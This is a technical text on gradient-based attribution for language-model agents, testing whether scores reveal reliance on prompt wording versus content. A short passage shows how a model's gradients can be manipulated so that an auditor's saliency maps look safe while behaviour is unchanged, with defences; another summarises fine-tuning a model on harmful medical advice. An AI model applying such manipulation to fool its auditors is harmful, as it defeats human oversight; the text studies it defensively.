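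Two attribution methods can score the same inputs differently, even for a function as simple as min($x_1$, $x_2$). Suppose both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from the baseline to the actual values, along which $x_1$ is always smaller, so $x_1$ gets the whole score of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method changes the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each causes. Whichever input changes last raises the output from 0 to 1, so each scores one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

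### An example with wording and content

Two artificial models show what the scores can reveal about wording. Let *t* be 1 if the prompt uses the training wording and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 if the prompt contains the task content and 0 otherwise. Each model outputs 1 for success and 0 for failure. The actual prompt has *t* = *c* = 1, and the baseline has *t* = *c* = 0.

One model outputs min(1, *t* + *c*), so either the wording or the content is enough for success. On the straight path, both inputs equal α, and the output rises with a slope of 1 in each input until α reaches one half, then stays flat. The integrated gradients are therefore 0.5 for both *t* and *c*. Another model outputs *t* × *c*, so success requires both. The slope in *t* is *c*, which equals α on the path, and integrating α from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 for *t* and, by symmetry, for *c*.

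Gradient times input and deletion do distinguish these models. A third model, which simply averages the two inputs, is useful for comparison:

| Output | Integrated gradients (*t*, *c*) | Gradient times input (*t*, *c*) | Drop after deleting only *t*, only *c* | Drop after deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *t* + *c*) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| *t* × *c* | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
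| (*t* + *c*) / 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The model with output *t* × *c* shows prompt overfitting because it fails when the wording changes. The model with output min(1, *t* + *c*) still succeeds under a new wording, but it has a different fault, since it would also succeed on the familiar wording with the content removed. Integrated gradients are the same for both models, so an even split between wording and content can occur with or without prompt overfitting.

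Gradient times input scores don't always add up to the change in output. They add up to 0 for min(1, *t* + *c*) and to 2 for *t* × *c*, although the output changed by 1 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with the same behaviour as min(1, *t* + *c*) to show that gradients and single deletions can both miss inputs that matter together. A researcher who saw only the two zero scores for min(1, *t* + *c*) might conclude that the model uses neither wording nor content, but deleting both at once corrects this. Gradient times input agrees with single deletion for the functions in the table, but not for all functions. With 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2, it gives 0 while deletion lowers the output by 1.

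To tell whether a model relies on wording or content, researchers need to replace the prompt's familiar wording without changing the task, then check the output. Gradients can suggest which words to change first.

### Choices that affect the scores

A researcher first has to choose which output to explain. Aissi and colleagues explain the probability of the agent's most likely action. That probability is relative to the other actions on the list, so a token can raise it by supporting that action or by counting against the others. The most likely action may also differ between prompt formulations. If an agent takes the mug when the prompt has labels but closes the fridge when it has tags, the two sets of scores explain different decisions and could easily highlight different parts of the prompt for that reason. Scoring the same action under every formulation avoids this problem.

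Another option is to explain the probability of taking the mug minus the probability of closing the fridge. Integrated gradients are linear, so the scores for this difference are the scores for taking the mug minus those for closing the fridge. Words that support both actions equally score zero, leaving those that favour one over the other.

The baseline matters just as much. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For text, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an embedding of all zeros and recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. An agent that picks from a list can't always meet that condition, because the probabilities of five actions, for example, average 0.2 whatever the input. The scores then explain the rise from the baseline probability rather than the whole probability. Researchers can also average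 the scores over several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states that these averaged scores add up to the output minus the mean output of the baselines.

A baseline can also be chosen to test one specific change to the prompt. For the goal swap in BabyAI-Text, it could be the prompt with "grey key" in place of "purple box", assuming that the two phrases have the same number of tokens. Every other token is the same in both prompts, so its $x_i - x_i'$ and its score are both zero. The scores of the goal words then add up to the change in output that the swap causes. The researcher could get that total by running the model on both prompts, and the gradients only divide it between the words. A baseline in a different formulation would be more useful for studying wording, but labels and tags have different numbers of tokens, so there is no obvious way to match them one to one.

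Integrated gradients also produce a score for each of the hundreds of numbers in a token's embedding, and these must be combined to score the token. Suppose a token had only three numbers, with scores of 0.30, −0.25 and 0.05. Adding the scores gives 0.10, which preserves completeness, and its sign shows whether the token raised or lowered the output. The length of the score vector, about 0.39, and the largest absolute value, 0.30, both lose the sign. A token whose scores mostly cancel out can also look important by the largest absolute value and unimportant by the sum. Image researchers face the same choice with the red, green and blue values of a pixel, and Wang and colleagues describe an early method that takes the largest absolute value.

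The last choice is how to combine token scores into a score for each section. In the example kitchen from TWC, the goal is three words long and the observation is 59. If each goal word scored 0.05 and each observation word 0.01, the goal would total 0.15 and the observation 0.59. The observation would then matter about four times as much as the goal by the sum, but only a fifth as much by the average. Sums show how much of the output a section accounts for, while averages show where the score is concentrated, so a paper needs to state which it uses.

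### Saliency in the tidying agents

Aissi and colleagues computed integrated gradients to find out which parts of the prompt their agents use. For each formulation, they scored the tokens in many game states, then grouped the scores under possible actions, goal, observation and inventory. Their main results are saliency maps for the smallest model, Flan-T5 78M, in TWC-Medium.

Before fine-tuning, the highest scores fell on the inventory under P1, which has the same labels as P0 in a different order. Under P0 and under P2, which has tags, they fell on the possible actions, and the scores for the two formulations were quite similar. After training on P0, the goal outscored the possible actions when the prompt was in P0, but the focus still moved to other parts when the formulation changed. The maps also differed between formulations after training on all four. Training on P1, P2 or P3 alone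 gave the same kind of result. Aissi and colleagues conclude that the formulation influences how the models process a prompt, even after training on several formulations. (Contrastive regularisation made the maps more even.)

They suggest that P0 and P2 look alike in the untrained model because both present the information in the same order. The comparison with P1 supports this. The focus moves in P1, which keeps P0's labels but changes the order, and stays the same in P2, which replaces the labels with tags but keeps the order. For this model, order seems to matter more than delimiters. The first section doesn't simply get the most attention, since P1 opens with the goal and the focus fell on the inventory.

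P3 could have been a further test of the explanation. It keeps the order of P0 but adds a 53-word introduction, so the possible actions are still the first of the four sections but no longer start the prompt. Aissi and colleagues don't discuss how the untrained model's P3 map fits their explanation.

The maps are harder to connect to prompt overfitting. Aissi and colleagues say that the variation in focus is linked to changes in performance, and both the maps and the success rates did vary after training on P0 alone. But the model trained on all four formulations also had uneven maps, and its success rates did not differ significantly between formulations. Uneven maps are therefore not a reliable sign that a model will fail under a new wording. Some of the variation may be harmless, with the model picking up the same information from a different position.

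High scores on the goal are also ambiguous, because the goal could raise the probability of an action without helping the agent choose between good and bad moves. "Clean the Kitchen", for example, is compatible with taking either the mug or the bottle. Scores for the difference between two actions would better show whether the goal helps the agent choose.

All four groups are kinds of content, and Aissi and colleagues describe no group for the words of the template, such as "Next action of the agent", the tags in P2 or the introduction in P3. They may have left these words out or counted them with the nearest section. If they left them out, the maps can't show how much the agent depends on wording, which was the main question. If they counted the label "Goal" as part of the goal section, a high score there might come from the label.

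The template's tokens could easily be added as a fifth group. Suppose the scores of all tokens add up to 0.60 and the four content sections account for 0.35. By completeness, the template accounts for the remaining 0.25. If this share were larger for P0 after training on P0 than before, the familiar template would be contributing more to the agent's decisions. The increase still wouldn't show that the agent fails without the template, because *t* × *c*, which is zero without the template, and min(1, *t* + *c*), which need not be, get equal scores.

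Aissi and colleagues also dropped the 5 percent of tokens with the highest scores in each section, to remove what they call perturbations from irrelevant tokens. But a token with a very high score may be the one that determines the action. In the kitchen example, "clean" and "mug" might well be among the top words in the observation. The filter also affects short and long sections differently. If each word is one token, it removes about three tokens from the 59-word observation and one from the 21-word list of actions. It removes either nothing or a third of the three-word goal, depending on how the researcher rounds. After the filter, the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

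Aissi and colleagues omit several other details that would affect how to read the maps. They don't state the baseline or say whether they "aggregated" the scores by section as a sum or an average. They also report no test of whether the differences between maps are larger than the differences between training runs. The maps are reasonable evidence that changing the formulation changes the gradients, at least in one small model, but weak evidence about what the agent needs to succeed.

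### Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning

A saliency map of a fine-tuned model mixes what the model learned in fine-tuning with what was there already. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, separate the two by computing integrated gradients on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning and subtracting:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{before}}$$

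If both sets of scores explain the same output and use the same baseline, completeness carries over:

$$\sum_i \Delta_i = \big[F_{\text{after}}(x) - F_{\text{before}}(x)\big] - \big[F_{\text{after}}(x') - F_{\text{before}}(x')\big]$$

The differences add up to the change that fine-tuning made on the real prompt minus the change it made on the baseline. If fine-tuning makes an action more likely by the same amount for every input, the differences add up to zero.

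Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts about urgent symptoms, the share of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. To check whether the harmful advice caused the drop, they fine-tuned a "placebo" copy on correct advice with the same settings, and its rate did not change significantly.

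They then computed how much each token in one prompt contributed to the response tokens, using a baseline of zeros. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score. After they subtracted the scores from before fine-tuning, "mild" ranked first, meaning its score had risen most. It also ranked first in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning with different random seeds. This pattern is consistent with the model having learned to play down symptoms, and the scores after fine-tuning alone would not have revealed it.

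The result is only suggestive, because it concerns a single example prompt and Ciaperoni and colleagues describe such differences as "primarily correlational". Subtracting the placebo's scores would show whether "mild" gained importance because of the bad advice or would have done so after any medical fine-tuning. Both models also need to be scored on the same response, since otherwise the gradients would be computed for different outputs.

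For the tidying agents, subtraction would remove any focus on the actions or inventory that the untrained model already had under each formulation. A researcher could then compare the changes under P0 and P2. A larger shift towards template words under P0 would suggest that the model learned something about its training prompt, while a similar shift under both would suggest a general effect of training.

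In the rest of the medical study, Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the two models' hidden states layer by layer and found the largest divergence in the third-to-last of 24 layers. They then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another. Putting the original model's states into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points, to 22.6 percent, recovering nearly two thirds of the drop after fine-tuning. Patching the third layer instead had no significant effect. In the other direction, putting the fine-tuned model's states into the original lowered its rate by 18.3 points.

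The patching result is much stronger evidence than the gradients, because the researchers intervened on the model and its behaviour changed. It is less impressive than it sounds, though, because they patched a late layer. By then the original model has done most of its processing, so the patch brings in most of its answer. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge that patching the last layer would trivially reproduce the original's output. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, they patched the thirteenth layer, out of 32 and 36 respectively, and the answers again moved towards the original model's, which is harder to dismiss as copying a nearly finished answer.

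They could also steer the fine-tuned model towards safer answers by subtracting from its hidden states a fixed direction that a probe used to tell the two models' responses apart. In another analysis, they broke the hidden states down into interpretable features. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had become less active, and none of these eight was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so features that fine-tuning suppresses are easy to miss without comparing the model with its earlier version.

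None of these interventions tests the claim about "mild", because they act on whole layers or directions. The simplest test would be to delete "mild" from the prompts and see whether the fine-tuned model recommends urgent care more often and the original model changes less.

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran a similar test with a different phrase, adding "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts they gave Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning. This phrase is task content, because a good adviser should take it into account. It significantly raised the original model's rate of urgent-care recommendations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points, but had little effect on the model with the harmful training. It also had no significant effect on a placebo model, this time trained on creative writing. The researchers conclude that the loss of sensitivity is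 not specific to the medical data. However, the placebo's interval of about −4 to 13 points overlaps heavily with the original model's, so the placebo may not have lost any sensitivity.

### Tracing scores through generated reasoning

The tidying agents choose an action directly from a list, but many newer agents write out their reasoning first. The prompt can then affect the action both directly and through that reasoning, which the model reads before it acts. Gradient scores computed directly from the prompt to the action leave out the effect through the reasoning.

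Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a way to include it. Every time the model generates a token, they score all the earlier tokens, both in the prompt and in the model's own text. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that each generated token has incoming shares that add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, the total influence of each token on every later one is

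$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the direct influences, $A^2$ those that pass through one generated token, and so on. The series ends because a token can only influence later ones.

Suppose an agent writes one thought, "the mug is out of place", and then chooses an action. The thought, treated as a single unit, gets 90 percent of its score from the prompt's content and 10 percent from its wording. The action gets 80 percent of its score from the thought, 15 percent directly from the wording and 5 percent directly from the content. Direct scores alone would make wording look three times as important as content. Adding the contributions through the thought gives wording 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23 and content 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77.

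To test the method, Walker and Ewetz used multi-step arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. The benefit of tracing depended heavily on how they had computed the scores:

| Model | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, traced | Sentence replacement, direct | Sentence replacement, traced |
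|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.237 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

With integrated gradients, tracing helped in two models and made almost no difference in the other two, but it helped in all four when the scores came from replacing whole sentences and measuring the fall in probability. The measure assumes that a model should draw about equally on every relevant sentence. A model that solved a problem by a shortcut would get a low mark even if the scores accurately reflected the shortcut.

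Removing negative scores is a particular problem for questions about wording. If unfamiliar tags lower the probability of the right action, their scores for that action are negative and become zero in the graph, which hides the harm. Walker and Ewetz removed negative values because passing them along many steps makes the totals unstable, and they report that keeping them made the explanations substantially worse. A researcher who suspects prompt overfitting would need to look at the signed scores at each step before building the graph.

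## Checking whether gradient scores match what the model uses

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's computation depends on. Saliency scores can look convincing without being faithful, for example if they highlight the words a person would have used to decide. Researchers rarely know in advance which words a model depends on, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They check whether the scores change when the model changes, whether removing high-scoring words changes the output, and whether a shortcut they planted gets high scores.

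### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency scores depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised it should change. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels right. They then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

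Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the ranking by signed score and the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

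The outline survives because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the input is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, the background scores zero in any model, so the digit stands out even if the gradients are noise. Tokens with unusually large embeddings could stand out in a prompt for the same reason. A map that shows only absolute values is therefore more likely to look the same for a trained and an untrained model.

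In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images had confounded the test. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a good map of the trained model highlights the digit, and a good map of a random model may highlight it too. The two maps can then match even if the method is sensitive to the model.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One model learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first model and the shape for the second, and both maps looked different from a random model's. The evidence is mainly example images, but it is enough to show that a method could unfairly fail the 2018 test. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that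 a useful method must depend on the model. They worry that, on well-chosen tasks, too many methods pass for the check to help anyone choose between them.

A method can pass the weight-randomization test and still give wrong scores. For example, if a method reversed the sign of every correct score, randomizing the model's weights would change its scores as much as it changes the correct ones.

For the tidying agents of Aissi and colleagues, a researcher could randomise the weights of Flan-T5 78M and recompute each section's score. If the possible actions still scored highest under P0, that section's length or position might explain the map just as well as anything the model had learned. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because a trained agent might also depend mostly on the possible actions.

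### Deleting and keeping words

Researchers can also check the scores by deleting the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those words, and measuring how much the output changes. If the scores are faithful, deleting a few top words should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those words should mostly preserve it.

The damaged prompts are unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that when zero vectors or random tokens replace words, the model's output shows how it extrapolates to strange inputs rather than what the missing words did. This problem is especially serious when studying prompt overfitting, because deleting almost anything makes the prompt unfamiliar and might hurt an overfitted model. The drop in performance would then seem to confirm the importance of whichever words the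 gradient scores had picked out. Deleting the same number of random words gives a fairer comparison.

The result also depends on how many words a test keeps. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replace its embedding with zeros, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and plain gradients 21. The test measures how much closer the model's output is to the original than it would be with an all-zero input. Random scores got 0.132 and both gradient methods got less than 0.09, so choosing words at random looked more faithful than using gradients.

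In January 2026, Huang and Chan proposed a correction that raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to the same power α, chosen so that their mean over the *m* tokens equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 have a mean of 0.53. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.5, whose mean is 0.7. The tokens stay in the same order, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

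After the correction, random scores came last on the film reviews and had the lowest average over five datasets, in both Llama and Mistral-7B. But when the test removed the high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores did as well as integrated gradients in one of the two models (0.499 each) and slightly better than plain gradients (0.490). Most methods also beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. The correction fixes an unfair comparison, but the gradient methods don't look very reliable after it. Integrated gradients may have done worse because Huang and Chan used a coarse approximation, with only 16 steps along the path.

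How the researcher removes words can also decide the result. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a study from March 2026, kept the top-scoring 20 percent of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

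In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty input 0.50. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the score is 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. When filler words replace the deleted ones, the score is 0.61 and the retention is 0.39. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The chosen words have higher retention than 92 percent of the random sets with deletion and 68 percent with filler.

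They tested seven models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. For scores based on attention (the weights a model uses to mix information between tokens), switching from deletion to filler moved the win rate across their 55 percent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. For gradient scores on the same model and task, the win rate fell only from 83.7 to 83.4 percent, so this case is weak evidence about gradient scores.

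The comparison with random words raises more doubt about gradient scores. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method had a win rate below 50 percent, so random words usually preserved more of the prediction. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient combinations. In the worst examples, the highest scores went to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

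Basu and Chakraborty also tested integrated gradients on BERT. The chosen words didn't significantly beat the random sets in any example from five datasets. But the test had little power to detect a real difference. It used 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. With their correction for testing many examples, about 50 of 500 examples would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant.

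In one of their smaller experiments, they gave GPT-2 the same film reviews with five phrasings of the instruction, and the win rate for gradient scores ranged from 46 to 65 percent. On the sentence-pair task, the win rate was 15 and 24 percent with two phrasings and 69 percent with a third. GPT-2 was only guessing on that task, though, as it chose the right answer out of three 31 to 34 percent of the time. Changing the wording can therefore change how faithful the scores are. Aissi and colleagues found different maps for different formulations, which may be because the model used the prompts differently or because the maps were more accurate for some formulations than for others.

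### Planting a shortcut

Because there is no correct answer to compare the scores with, researchers can build a model that relies on features they chose. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real examples, and labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens. They mixed these copies with the original data, trained a model, and checked whether the inserted tokens received the highest saliency scores.

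They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In another, the token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determines the label.

To make sure that the model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on new examples labelled by the shortcut alone. BERT got at least 99.7 percent right. A model that had trained only on the original data got 50 percent, so nothing else in the text gave away the answer. For short film reviews, the scoring methods found the following fractions of the planted tokens (LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence):

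| Scoring method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the gradient vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

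Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector identified the shortcut tokens almost perfectly for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. Integrated gradients did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline instead of zeros raised their score on the single-token shortcut from 0.29 to 0.71, still well below the score for gradient length. Using the mean of the gradient vector instead of its length made the method fail on BERT, probably because positive and negative values cancel out.

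These results come from one training run per model and use deliberately unusual tokens, but they still make it hard to trust a saliency map from an untested combination of method and model. The tests covered BERT and LSTM models, while Aissi and colleagues used Flan-T5 and integrated gradients with an unstated baseline. Bastings and colleagues show that such choices can determine whether a method works well or poorly.

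A method that finds a shortcut might also "find" it in a model that doesn't use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested for such false alarms in image models. They added a hospital tag to all training images of one class. A model counted as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85 percent of other images into that class, and as normal if none of the planted cues moved 10 percent or more. They then showed both models images with the tag, and measured how closely each saliency map resembled one that highlights only the tag. For integrated gradients, the similarity was:

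| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The researchers treat similarity values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and those above 0.75 as high. For dog breeds, both values are high, so a researcher using the map would suspect that both models relied on the tag, although only one did.

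The methods also performed poorly when the cue was a blurred background, which has no sharp outline to highlight. The order of sections in a prompt is a similar cue. If an agent succeeds only when the list of actions comes first, no single word carries that cue, so token scores cannot highlight it.

Cues that the researcher doesn't know about are even harder to detect. When the images didn't contain the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the model relied on it. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw maps from a gradient method gave a flawed dog-breed classifier a median recommendation of 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a spurious cue, and concludes that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. But someone who has fine-tuned a single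 agent usually has no clean model to compare it with.

### A planted test for wording and content

For prompt wording, the researcher already knows what to look for, since the template is in the prompt. The researcher must still distinguish a model that depends on the template from one that merely processes it. BabyAI-Text, a grid game, would suit this test. Suppose every scene has a purple box to the left and a grey key to the right. The prompt contains a heading, either "Goal" or "Target", followed by the name of one of the two objects. In this crossed design, all four combinations of heading and object are equally common, so neither predicts the other.

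The researcher fine-tunes two copies of the same model on the same prompts but rewards different moves:

| Heading | Object named | Copy that follows the wording | Copy that follows the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | purple box | left | left |
| Goal | grey key | left | right |
| Target | purple box | right | left |
| Target | grey key | right | right |

The researcher checks the training with the two middle rows, where the copies should make opposite moves. The researcher then computes each token's gradient score for the probability of turning left minus the probability of turning right. The heading should score highest in the copy that follows the wording, and the object should score highest in the copy that follows the content. A high score for the heading in the content copy would be a false alarm, as with the dog breeds.

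These two copies are extreme cases, and a method that separates them might fail on a real agent. A harder test would train, say, twenty copies with different random seeds on only the top and bottom rows, where both rules give the same answer. Some copies might depend more on the heading and others more on the object. The researcher can use the middle rows to measure which one each copy follows, then check whether the gradient scores predict it. If the heading's score is no higher in copies that follow the heading than in copies that follow the object, the method can't show which rule an agent learned.

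Neither version quite captures prompt overfitting, in which an agent uses the content but only when the wording is familiar. To create that fault, the researcher could reward one copy for going to the named object under "Goal" and for turning randomly under "Target", and reward another copy for going to the object under both headings. The two copies behave identically on a "Goal" prompt, so the researcher would have to detect the difference from the scores alone.

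Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline might well miss this difference, since they gave equal scores to the artificial models *t* × *c* and min(1, *t* + *c*). A baseline that replaces "Goal" with "Target" would reveal it. As with the goal swap, though, running the model on both prompts gives the same answer without gradients.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better tests can't make these methods reliable for every model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing at working out how a model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method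 based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorems also require a "moderately rich" class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

For example, suppose two models each take a single input *x*, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs *x*. The second model's output rises with a slope of 2 until *x* = 0.75, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with a slope of −2 to 1 at *x* = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. But increasing *x* slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

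The theorems imply that no rule that works for every network can predict, from a template word's integrated gradients alone, how the output would change if that word were replaced with something other than the baseline. They don't show that the scores fail for every network, or for the ones that fine-tuning usually produces. A planted test could still show that a method works well on a particular kind of model.

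They also don't apply to the length of the gradient vector, since those scores don't add up to the change in output. But a gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and replacing a label with a tag is a large change. As Madsen and colleagues explain, the gradient is a good guide to the effect of a large change only if the model is roughly linear over that distance, and standard training does not encourage this.

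Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, testing an agent with tags shows whether it fails with them. Gradients are more useful when there are too many changes to test each one. A 120-token prompt has 120 single-token deletions but 7,140 two-token deletions, and even imperfect gradient scores might help a researcher choose which pairs to test.

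*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features that occur together can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can depend on different features. For example, an agent trained only on P0 always sees the labels "Goal" and "Observation" together. One training run might produce an agent that depends on "Goal", and another might produce an equally successful agent that depends on "Observation". A single ranking of the two labels would then be wrong for one of the agents. This is a good reason to compute saliency maps for several training runs before drawing conclusions about the training method, though it is not an objection to a map of one particular agent.

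### Manipulated gradients

Someone can also make gradient scores misleading on purpose. According to Adebayo and colleagues, two teams had published attacks on saliency methods by 2018. In 2020, Junlin Wang and colleagues reported that a language model's gradients can be manipulated without changing its predictions.

This is possible because a function can have a steep slope while hardly changing in value. Take the artificial model *t* × *c*, which succeeds only with both the familiar wording (*t*) and the content (*c*), and add a small wave:

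$$F(t, c) = t \times c + 0.001\,\sin\big(500\,(c - t)\big)$$

The wave never changes the output by more than 0.001, but its slope is 0.5 in *c* and −0.5 in *t* wherever *t* = *c*, which is true all along the path that integrated gradients follow from the baseline to the real prompt. Adding the wave therefore raises the content score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the wording score from 0.5 to 0. The scores still add up to 1, so checking their total would not reveal the wave. The scores make the model appear to depend only on content, but it still fails when the wording changes.

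Defenders of attribution can reasonably answer that nobody would build such a wave into their own agent. The risk is greater for an auditor examining a model from a company that wants it to look safe. One partial defence is to average plain gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which would cancel this particular wave because its slope switches between positive and negative over very short distances. Another is to reword the prompt, which exposes the fault whatever the gradients look like because this test uses only the model's output.

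A more ambitious response is to train models so that their explanations are valid. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to fill in masked tokens. Because masks appeared in its inputs throughout training, masking a word to measure its effect no longer produces an unusual input. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, though the company was evaluating its own product.

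The same idea could work in fine-tuning, but it would interfere with a study of prompt overfitting, because an agent that often trains with its labels masked may learn to manage without them. The deletion test would then be more trustworthy, but its results would apply to a different agent from the one trained only on intact prompts.

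## Comparing hidden states across wordings

Gradient scores describe one prompt at a time. A researcher with access to hidden states can also put the same task content into several formulations and check whether the model turns them into similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

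Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Even a model that preserves all of the content can have similar states for prompts with the same wording and dissimilar states for prompts with the same content. These scores therefore don't establish that a model relies on wording, though Aissi and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion about their agents.

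### Which token and which layer

A 120-token prompt in a model with 24 layers produces 2,880 hidden states, and the result depends on which ones the researcher compares. The first token is a bad choice in a left-to-right (decoder-only) model such as GPT-Neo, because later tokens can't affect its state. Every P0 prompt in the tidying game starts with "Possible", so the first token's state is the same whatever is in the kitchen, and any two P0 prompts would have a similarity of exactly 1. Comparing P0 with P2 would only compare the state for "Possible" with the state for an angle bracket. The scores would suggest that the model encodes only wording, even if it plays the game well.

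Aissi and colleagues don't state which token or layer they used for their similarity scores. In Flan-T5, the encoder's first output token would be a reasonable choice because it can reflect the whole prompt. In GPT-Neo, they probably didn't use the ordinary first token, because the similarities they report between prompts in the same formulation are 0.994 to 0.997, not exactly 1.

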